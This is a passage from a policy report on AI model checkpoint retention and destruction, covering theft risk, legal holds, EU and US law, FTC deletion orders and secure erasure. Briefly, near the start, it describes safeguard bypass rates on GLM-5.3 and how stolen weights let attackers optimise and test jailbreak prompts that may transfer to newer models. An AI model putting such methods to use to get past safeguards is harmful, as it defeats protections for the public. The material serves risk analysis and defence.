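Many checkpoints come from before safety training or have had their safeguards removed. If the available open-weight models refuse dangerous requests, a stolen checkpoint that complies stays attractive even when it is less capable. This advantage now looks fairly small in cybersecurity. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. They published the work at Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI, so they have some interest in the comparison. If they are right, though, somebody who wants a capable and compliant hacking model has little need to steal an old checkpoint. A stolen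 checkpoint offers a larger advantage in fields where open-weight models lack the relevant knowledge or refuse more reliably.

Language models can reproduce some passages from their training text, and these may include private information. A person's medical details, for example, are no less private after a better open-weight model comes out. The loss depends on what was in the training data and how long its release could hurt somebody, which may be many years. A developer that trained on licensed or confidential material should probably treat this as a separate reason to set an early end date, especially if it has promised to delete the material itself.

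A stolen checkpoint could also help an attacker against models that are still in service. With the weights, an attacker can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to get past the safeguards, and can test millions of prompts without anyone noticing. Some of those prompts might also work on a newer model built from the same base, though how many is uncertain and depends on how much the developer changed in between. How long this risk lasts depends on the developer's own release cycle rather than the progress of open-weight models. If the company builds every product for two years on one base model, that base checkpoint stays useful to attackers for two years. The best time to reconsider keeping it is when the developer retires the last model built from it.

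The loss term *L* therefore falls in stages. A large part of it may disappear within three to ten months of release, while the rest depends on the data and the model's descendants. Using a single rate of decline for all checkpoints would understate the risk from some of the oldest ones.

### The longest-period rule and one isolated copy

Under ISO's longest-period rule, a checkpoint that serves more purposes is more likely to have a long retention period. If four teams each have an independent one-in-ten chance of needing a given checkpoint for a year, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one will.

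Keeping every copy of a checkpoint until the longest retention period ends undoes much of the benefit of a schedule. Take a checkpoint with two copies for rollback (14 days), one for research (180 days) and one for evaluation (365 days). Keeping all four for 365 days takes 1,460 copy-days. If each copy expires on its own date, the total is 573. If the research and evaluation teams can share a copy, it is 393. All three approaches preserve the checkpoint for a year, so keeping all four copies that long adds nothing to the record.

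The developer can also move the surviving copy to an isolated store, disconnected from outside networks. RAND recommends this at SL5 for all weights except those in production use. Suppose an isolated store has a 0.1 percent chance of theft per year, against 1 percent for each of the two ordinary stores in the earlier example. If the developer moves everything there and empties the other two, the chance of theft falls from 2.0 to 0.1 percent. If it must keep one ordinary store for checkpoints in daily use, the chance is 1.1 percent. If it adds the isolated copy without deleting the others, the chance rises to 2.1 percent, because there is one more place to attack.

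An isolated vault suits checkpoints that the developer must preserve but seldom needs to run, which include most of the legal and archival classes and many evaluation checkpoints after the main report is final. It is a poor place to keep checkpoints needed for rollback because retrieving them is slow. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, restoring the previous version took about 24 hours, and fetching the weights from an isolated vault would have added to that time. RAND expects developers at SL5 to put security well ahead of availability, even if that leaves them without the tools to diagnose a critical fault that remains in production.

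Research and evaluation teams also need to use the model. If they run their tests inside the isolated environment, it would need enough processors to run a frontier model, and these would sit idle much of the time. Otherwise, someone has to take a copy out, and that copy would need its own register entry and an early end date. A team that requests a copy every month would in effect have a working copy all year.

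A single copy can be lost to a failed disk or a corrupted file. The developer can check the file's fingerprint at set intervals, but this only detects damage and doesn't repair it. For a model that nobody could replace, a second isolated copy at another site is a reasonable precaution. If each site has the same 0.1 percent chance of theft, the second copy would roughly double the total risk to 0.2 percent, still a tenth of the risk from the two ordinary stores.

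Online cloud archives are cheap, but they aren't isolated in RAND's sense, since someone with the right credentials can fetch the file over the internet. At Google Cloud's rates, 2 TB of weights would cost about $27 a year in archive storage, compared with $447 in standard storage. Google Cloud charges for at least 365 days of archive storage, even if the customer deletes the file sooner. A developer whose schedule ends after 180 days should still delete the checkpoint then, because the remaining charge of about $14 is due either way.

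An isolated copy therefore resolves the conflict over how many copies to keep, but not over how long to keep them. The developer still keeps the last copy for the longest period any purpose requires, and a team can extend that period by adding a new purpose. The developer can limit this by requiring each extension to pass the decision rule on its own. Where a law sets the period, however, the developer must keep the copy for that long, however high the risk of theft.

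## Legal and policy duties to keep or destroy checkpoints

Few laws set a retention period for model weights. The AI laws of the EU, California and New York require developers to keep documents and test results, but not the model that produced those results. Lawsuits and investigations create most duties to keep a particular checkpoint, as well as the clearest duties to destroy one.

### What the EU requires developers to keep

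The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, including any frontier developer that sells in Europe. *Article 53* of the Act (European Commission online text, as of July 27, 2026) requires them to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover how the provider trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. The article mentions weights only in an exemption for certain models whose weights are already public.

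A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Under the 2024 text of Article 54, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has more detailed rules. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to keep descriptions of a model and its evaluations for ten years, and records of a serious incident for at least five years from the incident or the date of the record, whichever is later. The transparency chapter requires signatories to keep earlier versions of a model's documentation for at least ten years, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*.

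None of these rules covers weights, but some of the code's other duties are hard to carry out without the weights. After a serious incident, a developer has to analyze the root cause, including which outputs led to the harm and what contributed to them. It can get the outputs from logs, but it will usually need the model version that was running to find out why the model produced them. The developer should therefore move that version into the evaluation class as soon as it opens an investigation.

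The code also requires companies to give some outside evaluators access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version "if it exists". A developer that has deleted its helpful-only version can apparently offer the least restricted one it still has. A developer that keeps the helpful-only version for this purpose could be keeping it until the model leaves the market, much longer than its own tests would need.

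A company can also use an older model to skip some of the code's requirements for a new one, by showing that the new model is no riskier than this "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on up-to-date benchmarks, so the company may have to run the reference model again when the benchmarks change.

### The Commission's power to request weights

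The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient. The Commission can request access to the model and fine a provider that fails to give it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that this access may include the weights, the source code and everything else available to the provider's employees. The regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

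Neither text requires providers to keep old weights in case the Commission asks for them. A developer that deletes a retired model under an established schedule, when no request or investigation is expected, has probably not broken these rules. Deleting the model after receiving a request would be much harder to defend.

The regulation gives the Commission five years after a breach ends to impose a fine. Certain steps restart the five years, including a request for documents, a request for access and an invitation to a formal dialogue. The total can't exceed ten years, not counting time the case spends before the EU's Court of Justice. If a breach ended in January 2027 and the Commission requested access in December 2031, it could impose a fine until about the end of 2036.

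A developer therefore has good reason to keep proof of compliance for at least five years. It has less reason to keep weights that long, since it can use documents to settle most disputes about documentation. The steps that restart the five-year period would also be sensible triggers for a legal hold.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has one retention rule for developers in its sections on transparency and incident reporting. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer that redacts a document it has to publish must keep the unredacted information for five years. Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights, but the law doesn't specify how long they may or must keep those weights.

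SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's "storage" of a frontier model, as well as from its development, use or deployment. A large developer that assesses these risks should therefore consider its stored checkpoints. Deleting them would be one way to reduce the risk, although the law doesn't require it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, would originally have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to replicate the testing procedure. Developers would have had to keep these records while the model was deployed and for five years afterward.

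New York has since dropped that requirement. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, and the resulting compromise took much of its wording from California. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original article and adopted the five-year rule for unredacted information. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

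The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

| Law or code | What someone must keep | Minimum period | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 54 | Technical documentation, held by the EU representative | 10 years after the model goes on the market | Not required |
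| EU code, safety chapter | Descriptions of the model, its tests and its safety measures | 10 years after the model goes on the market | Not required |
| EU code, safety chapter | Records of serious incidents | 5 years | Not required |
| SB 53 | Unredacted information behind published documents | 5 years | Not required |
| RAISE Act, original text | Details of tests and their results | Deployment plus 5 years | Not required |
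| RAISE Act, amended text | Unredacted information behind published documents | 5 years | Not required |

### Repeating a test without the checkpoint

The original RAISE Act would have made the testing procedure repeatable, but not necessarily the result. Anyone with the questions, software and grading rules could run the same test on another model, but they would need the original checkpoint to reproduce the original score.

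The EU code's stricter definition of reproducibility includes obtaining consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A company can demonstrate this by, for example, having an independent team reproduce the results or giving the AI Office its test materials. The code's examples don't include weights. An independent reproduction remains useful evidence after the checkpoint is deleted, so a developer could arrange one for its most important tests before the deletion date.

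Saved answers can also partly replace a checkpoint, because a second grader with the full set can look for marking errors without running the model. The EU code requires companies to report at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples are too few to check the marking. If graders had marked 5 percent of the answers wrongly, a random sample of five would contain no errors about 77 percent of the time.

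A developer should keep all of a model's answers from its main safety tests. They take up far less space than the weights and can't be used to run the model, though answers about dangerous biology still need protection.

### Legal holds under Rule 37(e)

In the United States, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it is involved in a lawsuit or can reasonably anticipate one. Lawyers carry out this duty through a legal hold. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a federal court can do when a party loses electronically stored information that it should have preserved. Model weights are stored on disks, so they would almost certainly count as electronically stored information.

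The rule applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information and nobody can restore or replace it through further discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial). If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. The court must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence before it can impose the most severe penalties, which are telling the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavorable, dismissing the case and entering a default judgment.

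Under this rule, the number of copies matters less than whether an intact one survives. A developer that deletes one of three identical copies hasn't lost the information, and it can use the fingerprints in its register to prove that the other two are the same. If it deletes the last copy, retraining would probably not replace the evidence, because the new weights would be different. A team that forgets to turn off a rule that keeps only the latest *K* checkpoints may not have intended to destroy evidence, but it would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve it.

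In *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI*, Ramsden and Loring (2026) argue that not keeping information can be the right result under a defensible retention program. The problem arises when an organization can't explain whether it deleted something routinely or lost it despite a duty to preserve it. They recommend testing whether legal holds work, and the law firm Reed Smith advises organizations to disable automatic deletion during a hold.

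Both articles are mainly about prompts, outputs and logs, and neither discusses weights. A hold notice for a checkpoint should list the register number and fingerprint of each protected copy. It also has to reach the engineers who control the deletion software.

### Retention policies in court

The leading US case on following a retention policy is *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005). Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. As an investigation approached, Andersen managers reminded employees to follow the firm's document retention policy, and employees destroyed large quantities of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of corruptly persuading its employees to withhold or destroy documents.

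The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the jury instructions didn't require jurors to find that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The Court observed that companies commonly use retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government. It said that, under ordinary circumstances, a manager can lawfully tell employees to follow a valid policy.

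The decision supports routine deletion, but it doesn't protect a company that starts following its schedule only when it expects an investigation. A federal law passed in 2002, before the decision, makes it a crime to destroy records with intent to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that the person only anticipates. A checkpoint schedule is most credible if the developer adopts it before any dispute and applies it consistently.

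A company that poorly explains why it destroyed data may have to disclose its internal discussions of the decision. OpenAI deleted two book datasets in 2022, before authors sued the company. The authors allege that the books came from Library Genesis, a pirate site. OpenAI first said it deleted the datasets because they were no longer in use, then argued that its reasons were confidential under attorney-client privilege. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered the company to turn over internal messages about the deletion, including communications with its lawyers.

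Such messages could be expensive for OpenAI if they show that employees knew the copying was unlawful. US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, compared with an ordinary maximum of $30,000. If OpenAI had recorded a business reason for the deletion in a dated schedule entry, it would have had an explanation from the time and less need to rely on its lawyers' later account. The authors could still have challenged the deletion.

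### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

The same litigation produced the best-known example of a court overriding an AI company's routine deletion. The May order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), recounts that in January 2025 Wang refused the news organizations' request that OpenAI preserve all of ChatGPT's output logs. Wang asked whether OpenAI could instead separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI was reluctant to accept a blanket duty to preserve.

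On May 13, Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted by Mondaq. The order applied even when users or privacy regulations required deletion. OpenAI called the order unduly burdensome, citing 300 million weekly users and months of engineering work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy*.

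At a hearing two weeks later, Wang assured OpenAI that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. He considered it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in* (2025) reports. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September, after more than four months.

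No public court order appears to have required a developer to preserve weights or a particular model version. A court could easily issue one, and the cost of complying would depend on the order's scope. At the storage prices in the worked schedule, keeping the 2 TB of weights for one released model would cost about $450 a year, while keeping one full training state for each of 500 checkpoints would cost about $1.6 million. Every storage system holding those checkpoints would also need strong protection.

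Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) recommends proposing narrower alternatives to broad demands and tracking the costs of preservation to justify ending it later. For weights, a developer could offer to keep the versions that served customers during the disputed period and let other checkpoints expire. The law firm also advises companies to build systems that can pause deletion for one region or product. On a training cluster, a similar system would protect selected checkpoints while continuing to delete others, so that the disks don't fill up.

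### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, over allegations that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face-recognition models and algorithms it had built using its users' photos.

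A 2022 settlement required WW (formerly Weight Watchers) to delete algorithms built on children's data that Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children, had collected without proper parental consent. The FTC imposed a similar remedy on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over its use of face recognition in stores.

None of these cases involved a frontier language model. The orders typically cover models developed "in whole or in part" with the unlawful data. If one dataset in a large training run were unlawful, the developer could have to destroy every checkpoint saved after the model first trained on it, as well as the fine-tuned and compressed versions made from those checkpoints. The "made from" field in the copy register would help the developer find them all.

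Such an order might not cover a full training state saved before the unlawful data entered the run. Suppose a developer has spent $78 million on training, RAND's figure for GPT-4, and the unlawful data came in 60 percent of the way through. A clean checkpoint from just before then could save about $47 million in retraining. Keeping one checkpoint before each major change in the training data might therefore pass the decision rule, though keeping hundreds would be hard to justify. The developer would also need a record of which data the run used at each step.

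The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* requires Anthropic to destroy pirated files but not its trained models. A group of authors sued the company for downloading pirated books, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, and any copies made from them, subject to its duties to preserve evidence. In an earlier ruling, the judge had found that training on the books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

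### Privacy law and storage limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organizations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. In certain circumstances, people can also demand that organizations erase data about them. These rules apply to a checkpoint only if its weights contain personal data.

In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, directly or through prompts, is insignificant. The Board accepts that a regulator might order the deletion of an unlawfully developed model if less drastic measures aren't enough.

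A developer may have to assess some checkpoints separately from the released model. The released model may have training and output filters that make it less likely to repeat a person's address, while a checkpoint from before that training may repeat it readily. If the early checkpoint contains personal data, possible research use is a weak reason to keep it indefinitely. The GDPR allows longer storage for scientific research, but only with safeguards. An approved project, a named purpose and an end date would give the developer a much better argument for keeping the checkpoint.

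Erasing one person's data from a trained model is difficult because it may be spread across many weights. Developers can block outputs about the person or train the model not to produce them, but either method may leave traces of the data, and neither changes older checkpoints. Destroying old checkpoints once they have served their purpose is therefore one of the few reliable ways to reduce the number of models that contain the person's data.

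### Whether weights contain copies of protected works

Courts disagree about whether weights can contain copies of the works a model learned from. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, in a case over song lyrics. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics, which counted as reproduction under copyright law. Simple prompts could get the models to output much of the text.

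The same month, the High Court in London ruled largely for Stability AI against Getty Images, a photo agency. It held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy because they didn't store or reproduce Getty's photographs. The rulings concern different kinds of models and different national laws, and both came from first-instance courts, so either may change on appeal.

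In *Bartz*, the US judge found that training Anthropic's models was fair use even if the models had retained compressed copies of the books, so the court didn't have to decide whether they had.

If other courts follow the Munich ruling, storing checkpoints will carry more legal risk, because every backup could count as another copy of the lyrics, even if no customer ever used the model. US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies as part of a final judgment, and The New York Times requested the destruction of GPT models containing its articles when it sued OpenAI in 2023. A developer that expects such a claim can't delete the checkpoints to avoid it, because it must preserve them as evidence.

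### Deletion clauses in safety policies

Developers can also voluntarily promise to delete weights. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched safeguards to a model's capabilities, made deletion a last resort. Anthropic would delete a model's weights if the model needed stronger security than the company could provide and temporary measures couldn't adequately reduce the risk. The company expected to need such strong restrictions only rarely.

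Anthropic has since revised the policy, so the 2024 clause may no longer bind the company. The clause applied only in an emergency. It didn't set retention periods or require Anthropic to delete old checkpoints that it could protect adequately.

The EU code is milder. When a company finds a model's risks unacceptable, the code requires measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model and improving its safeguards, but it doesn't mention destroying the weights. These measures work for risks from customers using the model, but a withdrawn model can still be stolen. A developer's own schedule could require it to destroy a model it can't secure, once counsel confirms that no hold or other legal duty prevents this.

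### Which duty comes first

No statute ranks all these duties, so the ranking below is a working rule based on how courts and regulators have treated conflicts between them. Counsel would need to check it against the exact wording of any court or regulatory order.

| Priority | Source of the duty | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An order from a court or regulator addressed to the developer | Follows its terms, including any exceptions |
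| 2 | A legal hold, or a law that requires the material to be kept | Suspends deletion of what it covers |
| 3 | A law that requires deletion, such as the GDPR | Deletes the material unless an exception applies |
| 4 | A contract, private settlement or public promise | Carries it out if no higher duty prevents this |
| 5 | The retention schedule | Applies the ordinary period and action |

A hold usually takes priority over a duty to destroy because a developer can delete a checkpoint later but can't restore one it has destroyed. Destruction requirements often include exceptions for material that must be kept. The *Bartz* settlement exempts evidence that Anthropic has to preserve, and FTC deletion orders commonly exempt material that the law requires a company to keep. The GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply to data that is necessary for legal claims.

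Conflicts between different countries' laws are harder to resolve. A US court can order a company to produce evidence even if a foreign law forbids it, as the Supreme Court held in 1987, but the foreign regulator doesn't have to accept that order as an excuse. The GDPR's exception for legal claims may cover a legal hold on a few model versions, but it would be harder to apply to every checkpoint a company has saved.

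Suppose the FTC orders a developer to delete, within 90 days, every model trained on a set of children's voice recordings. One of these models is a checkpoint with four identical copies, and its evaluation period ended last week. Some of the parents have sued, so counsel has placed the checkpoint under a legal hold. Under the retention schedule alone, the developer would delete all four copies immediately, but the hold prevents this.

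Counsel then checks whether the FTC order has an exception for evidence. If it does, the developer can seek the parents' agreement, or the court's permission, to keep one copy and destroy the other three. The developer moves the remaining copy to isolated storage, informs the FTC and prohibits use of the model outside the lawsuit. If the order has no exception, the developer should ask the FTC and the court to resolve the conflict before the 90 days run out. Once the lawsuit ends and counsel lifts the hold, the developer destroys the last copy under the FTC's order, without starting a new retention period.

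## Destroying checkpoints and proving it was done

This example applies ISO's three steps of disposition (confirm permission, act, document) to one expired checkpoint. Copy C-20418, the example entry from the copy register, holds a model's weights from the end of pre-training. Suppose the safety team finalizes its test report on January 15, 2027, so the 90-day period ends on April 15. By then the checkpoint has three copies, all kept for evaluation: C-20377 in the company's main store, C-20418 on an evaluation server, and a 4-bit version in the company's cloud account, where outside testers used it.

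### Confirming permission

On April 15, the register flags all three copies. Software can look for any other purposes, later end dates and legal holds that somebody has entered, but people have to do the rest of the check.

The State Records Office of Western Australia's *Records Retention, Disposal and Destruction* (2026), a guideline for the state's public bodies, has staff who know the subject review the material before the head of the organization or an authorized delegate approves its destruction. Reviewers must keep anything relevant to a current or expected lawsuit or investigation. They also consider whether the material has become more valuable since its retention period was set. For C-20418, the head of evaluations might ask for an extension because a new version of a test is due in May.

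Because ISO ties the level of approval to the nature of the material, the levels for checkpoints might look like this:

| Material | Who approves | Who erases it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine rollback saves | Head of training, once, through the schedule | Software |
| Spare copies of an evaluation or research checkpoint | Owner of the class | Software |
| Last copy of an evaluation or research checkpoint | Owner of the class and a security manager | Two people |
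| Last copy of a released model | Executives, after advice from counsel | Two people, with a witness |

Destroying all three copies in the example includes destroying the last one, so it needs two approvals. If the approvers sign on April 16 and the final erasure runs on April 30, their approvals may be out of date because counsel may have issued a hold in between. The software should check again for holds immediately before it erases anything.

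### What counts as destroying weights

ISO's test for destruction, "beyond any possible reconstruction", is hard to meet for weights, because someone may be able to rebuild a deleted checkpoint from other files.

If a team averages checkpoints *A* and *B* to make a new model, *M* = (*A* + *B*)/2, and later destroys *B*, anyone who has *A* and *M* can calculate *B* = 2*M* − *A*. The same method works for an equal average of twenty checkpoints if the other nineteen survive, but the result could be imprecise because any rounding error in the average would be multiplied by twenty. A destroyed parent model can also be calculated from its fine-tuned version if the company keeps a separate file of the differences between them.

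Retraining from an earlier full training state would probably produce only a close relative, but that would be just as useful to a thief.

Taken literally, ISO's definition could also require a developer to destroy many related checkpoints. That would go too far, since the checkpoints related to an end-of-pre-training checkpoint include the released model. A more workable rule is to destroy the file and every converted or compressed version of it, then check whether someone could calculate the original from the remaining files. If so, the developer should either destroy enough of them to prevent this or record why it is keeping them.

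Partial erasure isn't safe, because a thief who recovered most of a model's weights might be able to repair the gaps with further training. A random 1 percent of the weights is almost useless for running the model, though, whereas a single surviving page of a medical file can harm the patient.

NIST published the current edition of SP 800-88, its guide to erasing storage devices, in September 2025. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the public draft of that edition, uses a more practical standard than ISO's. It defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so a developer has to decide which attackers it wants to stop. For frontier weights, these include states, which the draft assumes can use the most advanced laboratory techniques.

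### Overwriting, purging and physical destruction

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where it is stored. The contents stay on the disk until other data overwrites them. The State Records Office of Western Australia lists deletion as an unacceptable method of destruction. Public Record Office Victoria, another Australian state's archives authority, accepts deletion for systems in active use but recommends overwriting highly sensitive records.

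A training cluster that saves new checkpoints at the Ling Team's rate of about 420 TB a day would fill a 10,000 TB store in 24 days. But the new files are not guaranteed to overwrite a particular deleted checkpoint, so deletion alone is not secure enough for frontier weights.

Chandramouli and Hibbard describe three stronger methods, called clear, purge and destroy. Clearing usually means overwriting all the space a user can reach, which protects against simple attempts to recover data through the drive's ordinary connection. It works less well on flash drives, which keep spare space that users can't reach and move data around to spread wear. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 GB of physical space but only 900 GB available to the user, so up to 124 GB of old data could survive. Some organizations used to overwrite hard drives as many as 39 times. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against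 this because it adds very little protection, and recommend purging or destroying the drive instead.

Purging is meant to prevent even advanced laboratories from recovering the data, while leaving the drive potentially reusable. It generally relies on commands built into the drive, which can reach areas that ordinary overwriting misses. The developer has to trust that the manufacturer implemented these commands properly. Degaussing, which applies a strong magnetic field, can purge older magnetic disks but doesn't reliably erase flash drives. Existing degaussing equipment may also be too weak for some newer magnetic disks.

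Physical destruction includes burning, melting and dissolving a drive. Modern drives pack data so densely that even small fragments can hold a lot of it, so the draft reserves shredding and pulverizing for the least sensitive data. Western Australia's guideline is less strict about technique and lists pulverizing and crushing as options for faulty drives. The stricter advice makes sense for model weights.

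Physical destruction methods, such as melting, mostly work on whole drives, but a large storage system may spread one checkpoint across hundreds of drives that also hold other files. A developer can't destroy all of those drives every time a checkpoint expires, so these methods are more useful when drives break or reach the end of their lives.

### Destroying the encryption key

Cryptographic erasure can destroy a single checkpoint without damaging anything else on the same drives. The developer encrypts the checkpoint before storing it, then destroys every copy of the key when the retention period ends. A typical key is 256 bits long, so the developer has to erase only 32 bytes per copy instead of 2 TB. An attacker guessing the key would face about 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

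Overwriting a 20 TB drive at 250 MB per second takes about 22 hours, whereas Chandramouli and Hibbard estimate that cryptographic erasure typically takes a fraction of a second. It may also be the only practical way to purge weights in cloud storage, since customers have no access to the physical drives.

For checkpoints to expire separately, each copy needs its own encryption key. The storage industry association SNIA (2024) describes drives that can encrypt each write with a different key. A separate system stores the keys, and the drive does not retain them when it loses power. SNIA's example is erasing one person's data from a shared drive, and the same feature could erase one checkpoint.

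A very large checkpoint may need several encryption keys. The latest standard for the encryption used in most self-encrypting drives recommends protecting no more than about 1.1 TB with one key (Chandramouli, Suhler and colleagues, 2026, *The Storage Security Shake-Up*). At that limit, 2 TB of weights need two keys and a 14 TB full training state needs thirteen. The developer can encrypt all of these keys with one "wrapping" key and destroy only the wrapping key, provided no unwrapped copies of the others survive.

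Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on cryptographic erasure if someone stored sensitive data on a device before turning on encryption, or if nobody knows whether this happened. Their advice would apply to a training machine that saved unencrypted checkpoints to its own disk for a week, and to an evaluation server where a tester had converted the weights to another format and saved them without encryption.

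The method also fails if a copy of the key survives, for example in a backup. If the developer keeps only one copy, a hardware fault could make the checkpoint unrecoverable, but every extra copy must be found and destroyed later. Keys are also far easier to steal than weights because they are only 32 bytes long. A thief who had already taken the encrypted file would need only the key to read it.

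A drive can also report a successful erasure when a key is still there. The draft includes a sample manufacturer's statement for an imaginary drive with a defect in the place where it stores a key. The drive tries to overwrite the key and reports success if the rest of the operation succeeds, even if the overwrite fails.

NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), an announcement of the final edition, lists new guidance on when organizations can use keys managed outside the storage device. This matters for cloud storage, where the provider often manages the keys and the customer can't easily confirm that the provider has destroyed them. A developer that plans to rely on cryptographic erasure should generate and store its own keys.

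### Testing the result

The draft separates verification, which checks whether the procedure finished properly, from validation, which determines whether it got rid of the data. Degaussing a flash drive could pass verification but fail validation. The three copies in the example need different methods and tests.

| Copy | Method | Test |
|---|---|---|
| C-20377, main store | Destroy its key, then delete the file | Confirm that no copy of the key remains and that nobody can open the file |
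| C-20418, evaluation server | Purge the whole drive, since testers may have saved unencrypted files on it | Check the drive's completion report and read a random sample of blocks |
| 4-bit version, cloud account | Destroy the key, which the company holds, then delete the file | Confirm that the old credentials no longer open it, and get the provider's deletion record |

Reading a sample of a drive's blocks takes little work. If 1 percent of the blocks still held old data, reading 500 at random would find some of it more than 99 percent of the time. Chandramouli and Hibbard consider sampling unnecessary unless the organization requires it, but a developer might reasonably require it for frontier weights. However, an ordinary read can't reach a flash drive's spare space, and a sample of encrypted data looks random whether or not the key still exists.

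Staff also need to check backups and stored versions. If a backup will take another 30 days to expire, the register entry should stay open until then. Otherwise the certificate would describe the checkpoint as destroyed while someone could still restore it.

### What a certificate can prove

The draft recommends a certificate for each device that lists the device's serial number, the method and tool used, and the name and signature of whoever checked the result. The State Records Office of Western Australia also expects a record of who authorized the destruction and under which retention rule. A certificate for a checkpoint should also list the register number and fingerprint of each copy, because a drive's serial number doesn't identify the files that were on it.

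A certificate with this information is good evidence that particular people erased particular copies on a particular date, as long as they were honest and competent. It can't show that no other copy exists. Chandramouli and Hibbard similarly note that if an organization loses track of some devices, its certificates cover only the ones it sanitized. Their guidance assumes that an organization already knows where its sensitive information is, but finding every copy is often the hardest part of destroying a checkpoint.

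Experts haven't agreed on how much evidence is enough to prove destruction. In January 2026, Chandramouli and colleagues listed what counts as "proof" of sanitization among open questions about the standards.

The certificate should therefore claim only what the developer can support, such as "We erased the three registered copies and found no others in the systems listed below." It should not claim that the model no longer exists. If another copy turns up later, the developer should add a correction and keep the original certificate as a record of what it knew at the time.

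### Checking for copies the certificate missed

The most direct check is another search for unregistered copies. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that one exists, and a search would find it 80 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2 percent. Repeating the search with the same tool would probably help much less, because it would miss the same places again. Searching somewhere new, such as the access logs, would be better.

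If the logs show that an account read all 2 TB of checkpoint C-20418 in February, the read should match either a test run or a new entry in the register. If it matches neither, someone may have made a copy. The developer has to keep the logs for longer than the checkpoint, because it will need this evidence after the checkpoint is destroyed.

Drives can also leave the building with data still on them. NIST's catalogue of security controls covers records of equipment entering and leaving a facility and regular reviews of physical access logs. A developer could use these records to check that every drive it has bought is in use, in storage or listed on a destruction certificate.

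Auditors can test a sample of past deletions by trying to recover the files. If they check 59 randomly chosen deletions and find no failures, they can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 5 percent. They should also pick large files from the company's disks and look for them in the register, because auditors who start only from the register will miss any copy that isn't in it.

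NIST's controls, as listed by Open Security Architecture, also include regular tests of the erasure procedures. A developer could do this safely with a dummy checkpoint full of random numbers. Staff would copy it to several places, let it expire in the normal way, and then ask a security team to find or recover it.

An outside witness makes it harder for a company to file a false certificate. The witness can watch two employees destroy a key and compare its identifier with the register, without access to the weights. But this doesn't help find hidden copies if the witness sees only what the company chooses to show. Letting the witness choose which deletions to audit and which systems to search would make the check much stronger. It would also reveal sensitive information about where the company keeps its models, so the witness should see only the relevant register entries.

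### Preventing wrongful deletion

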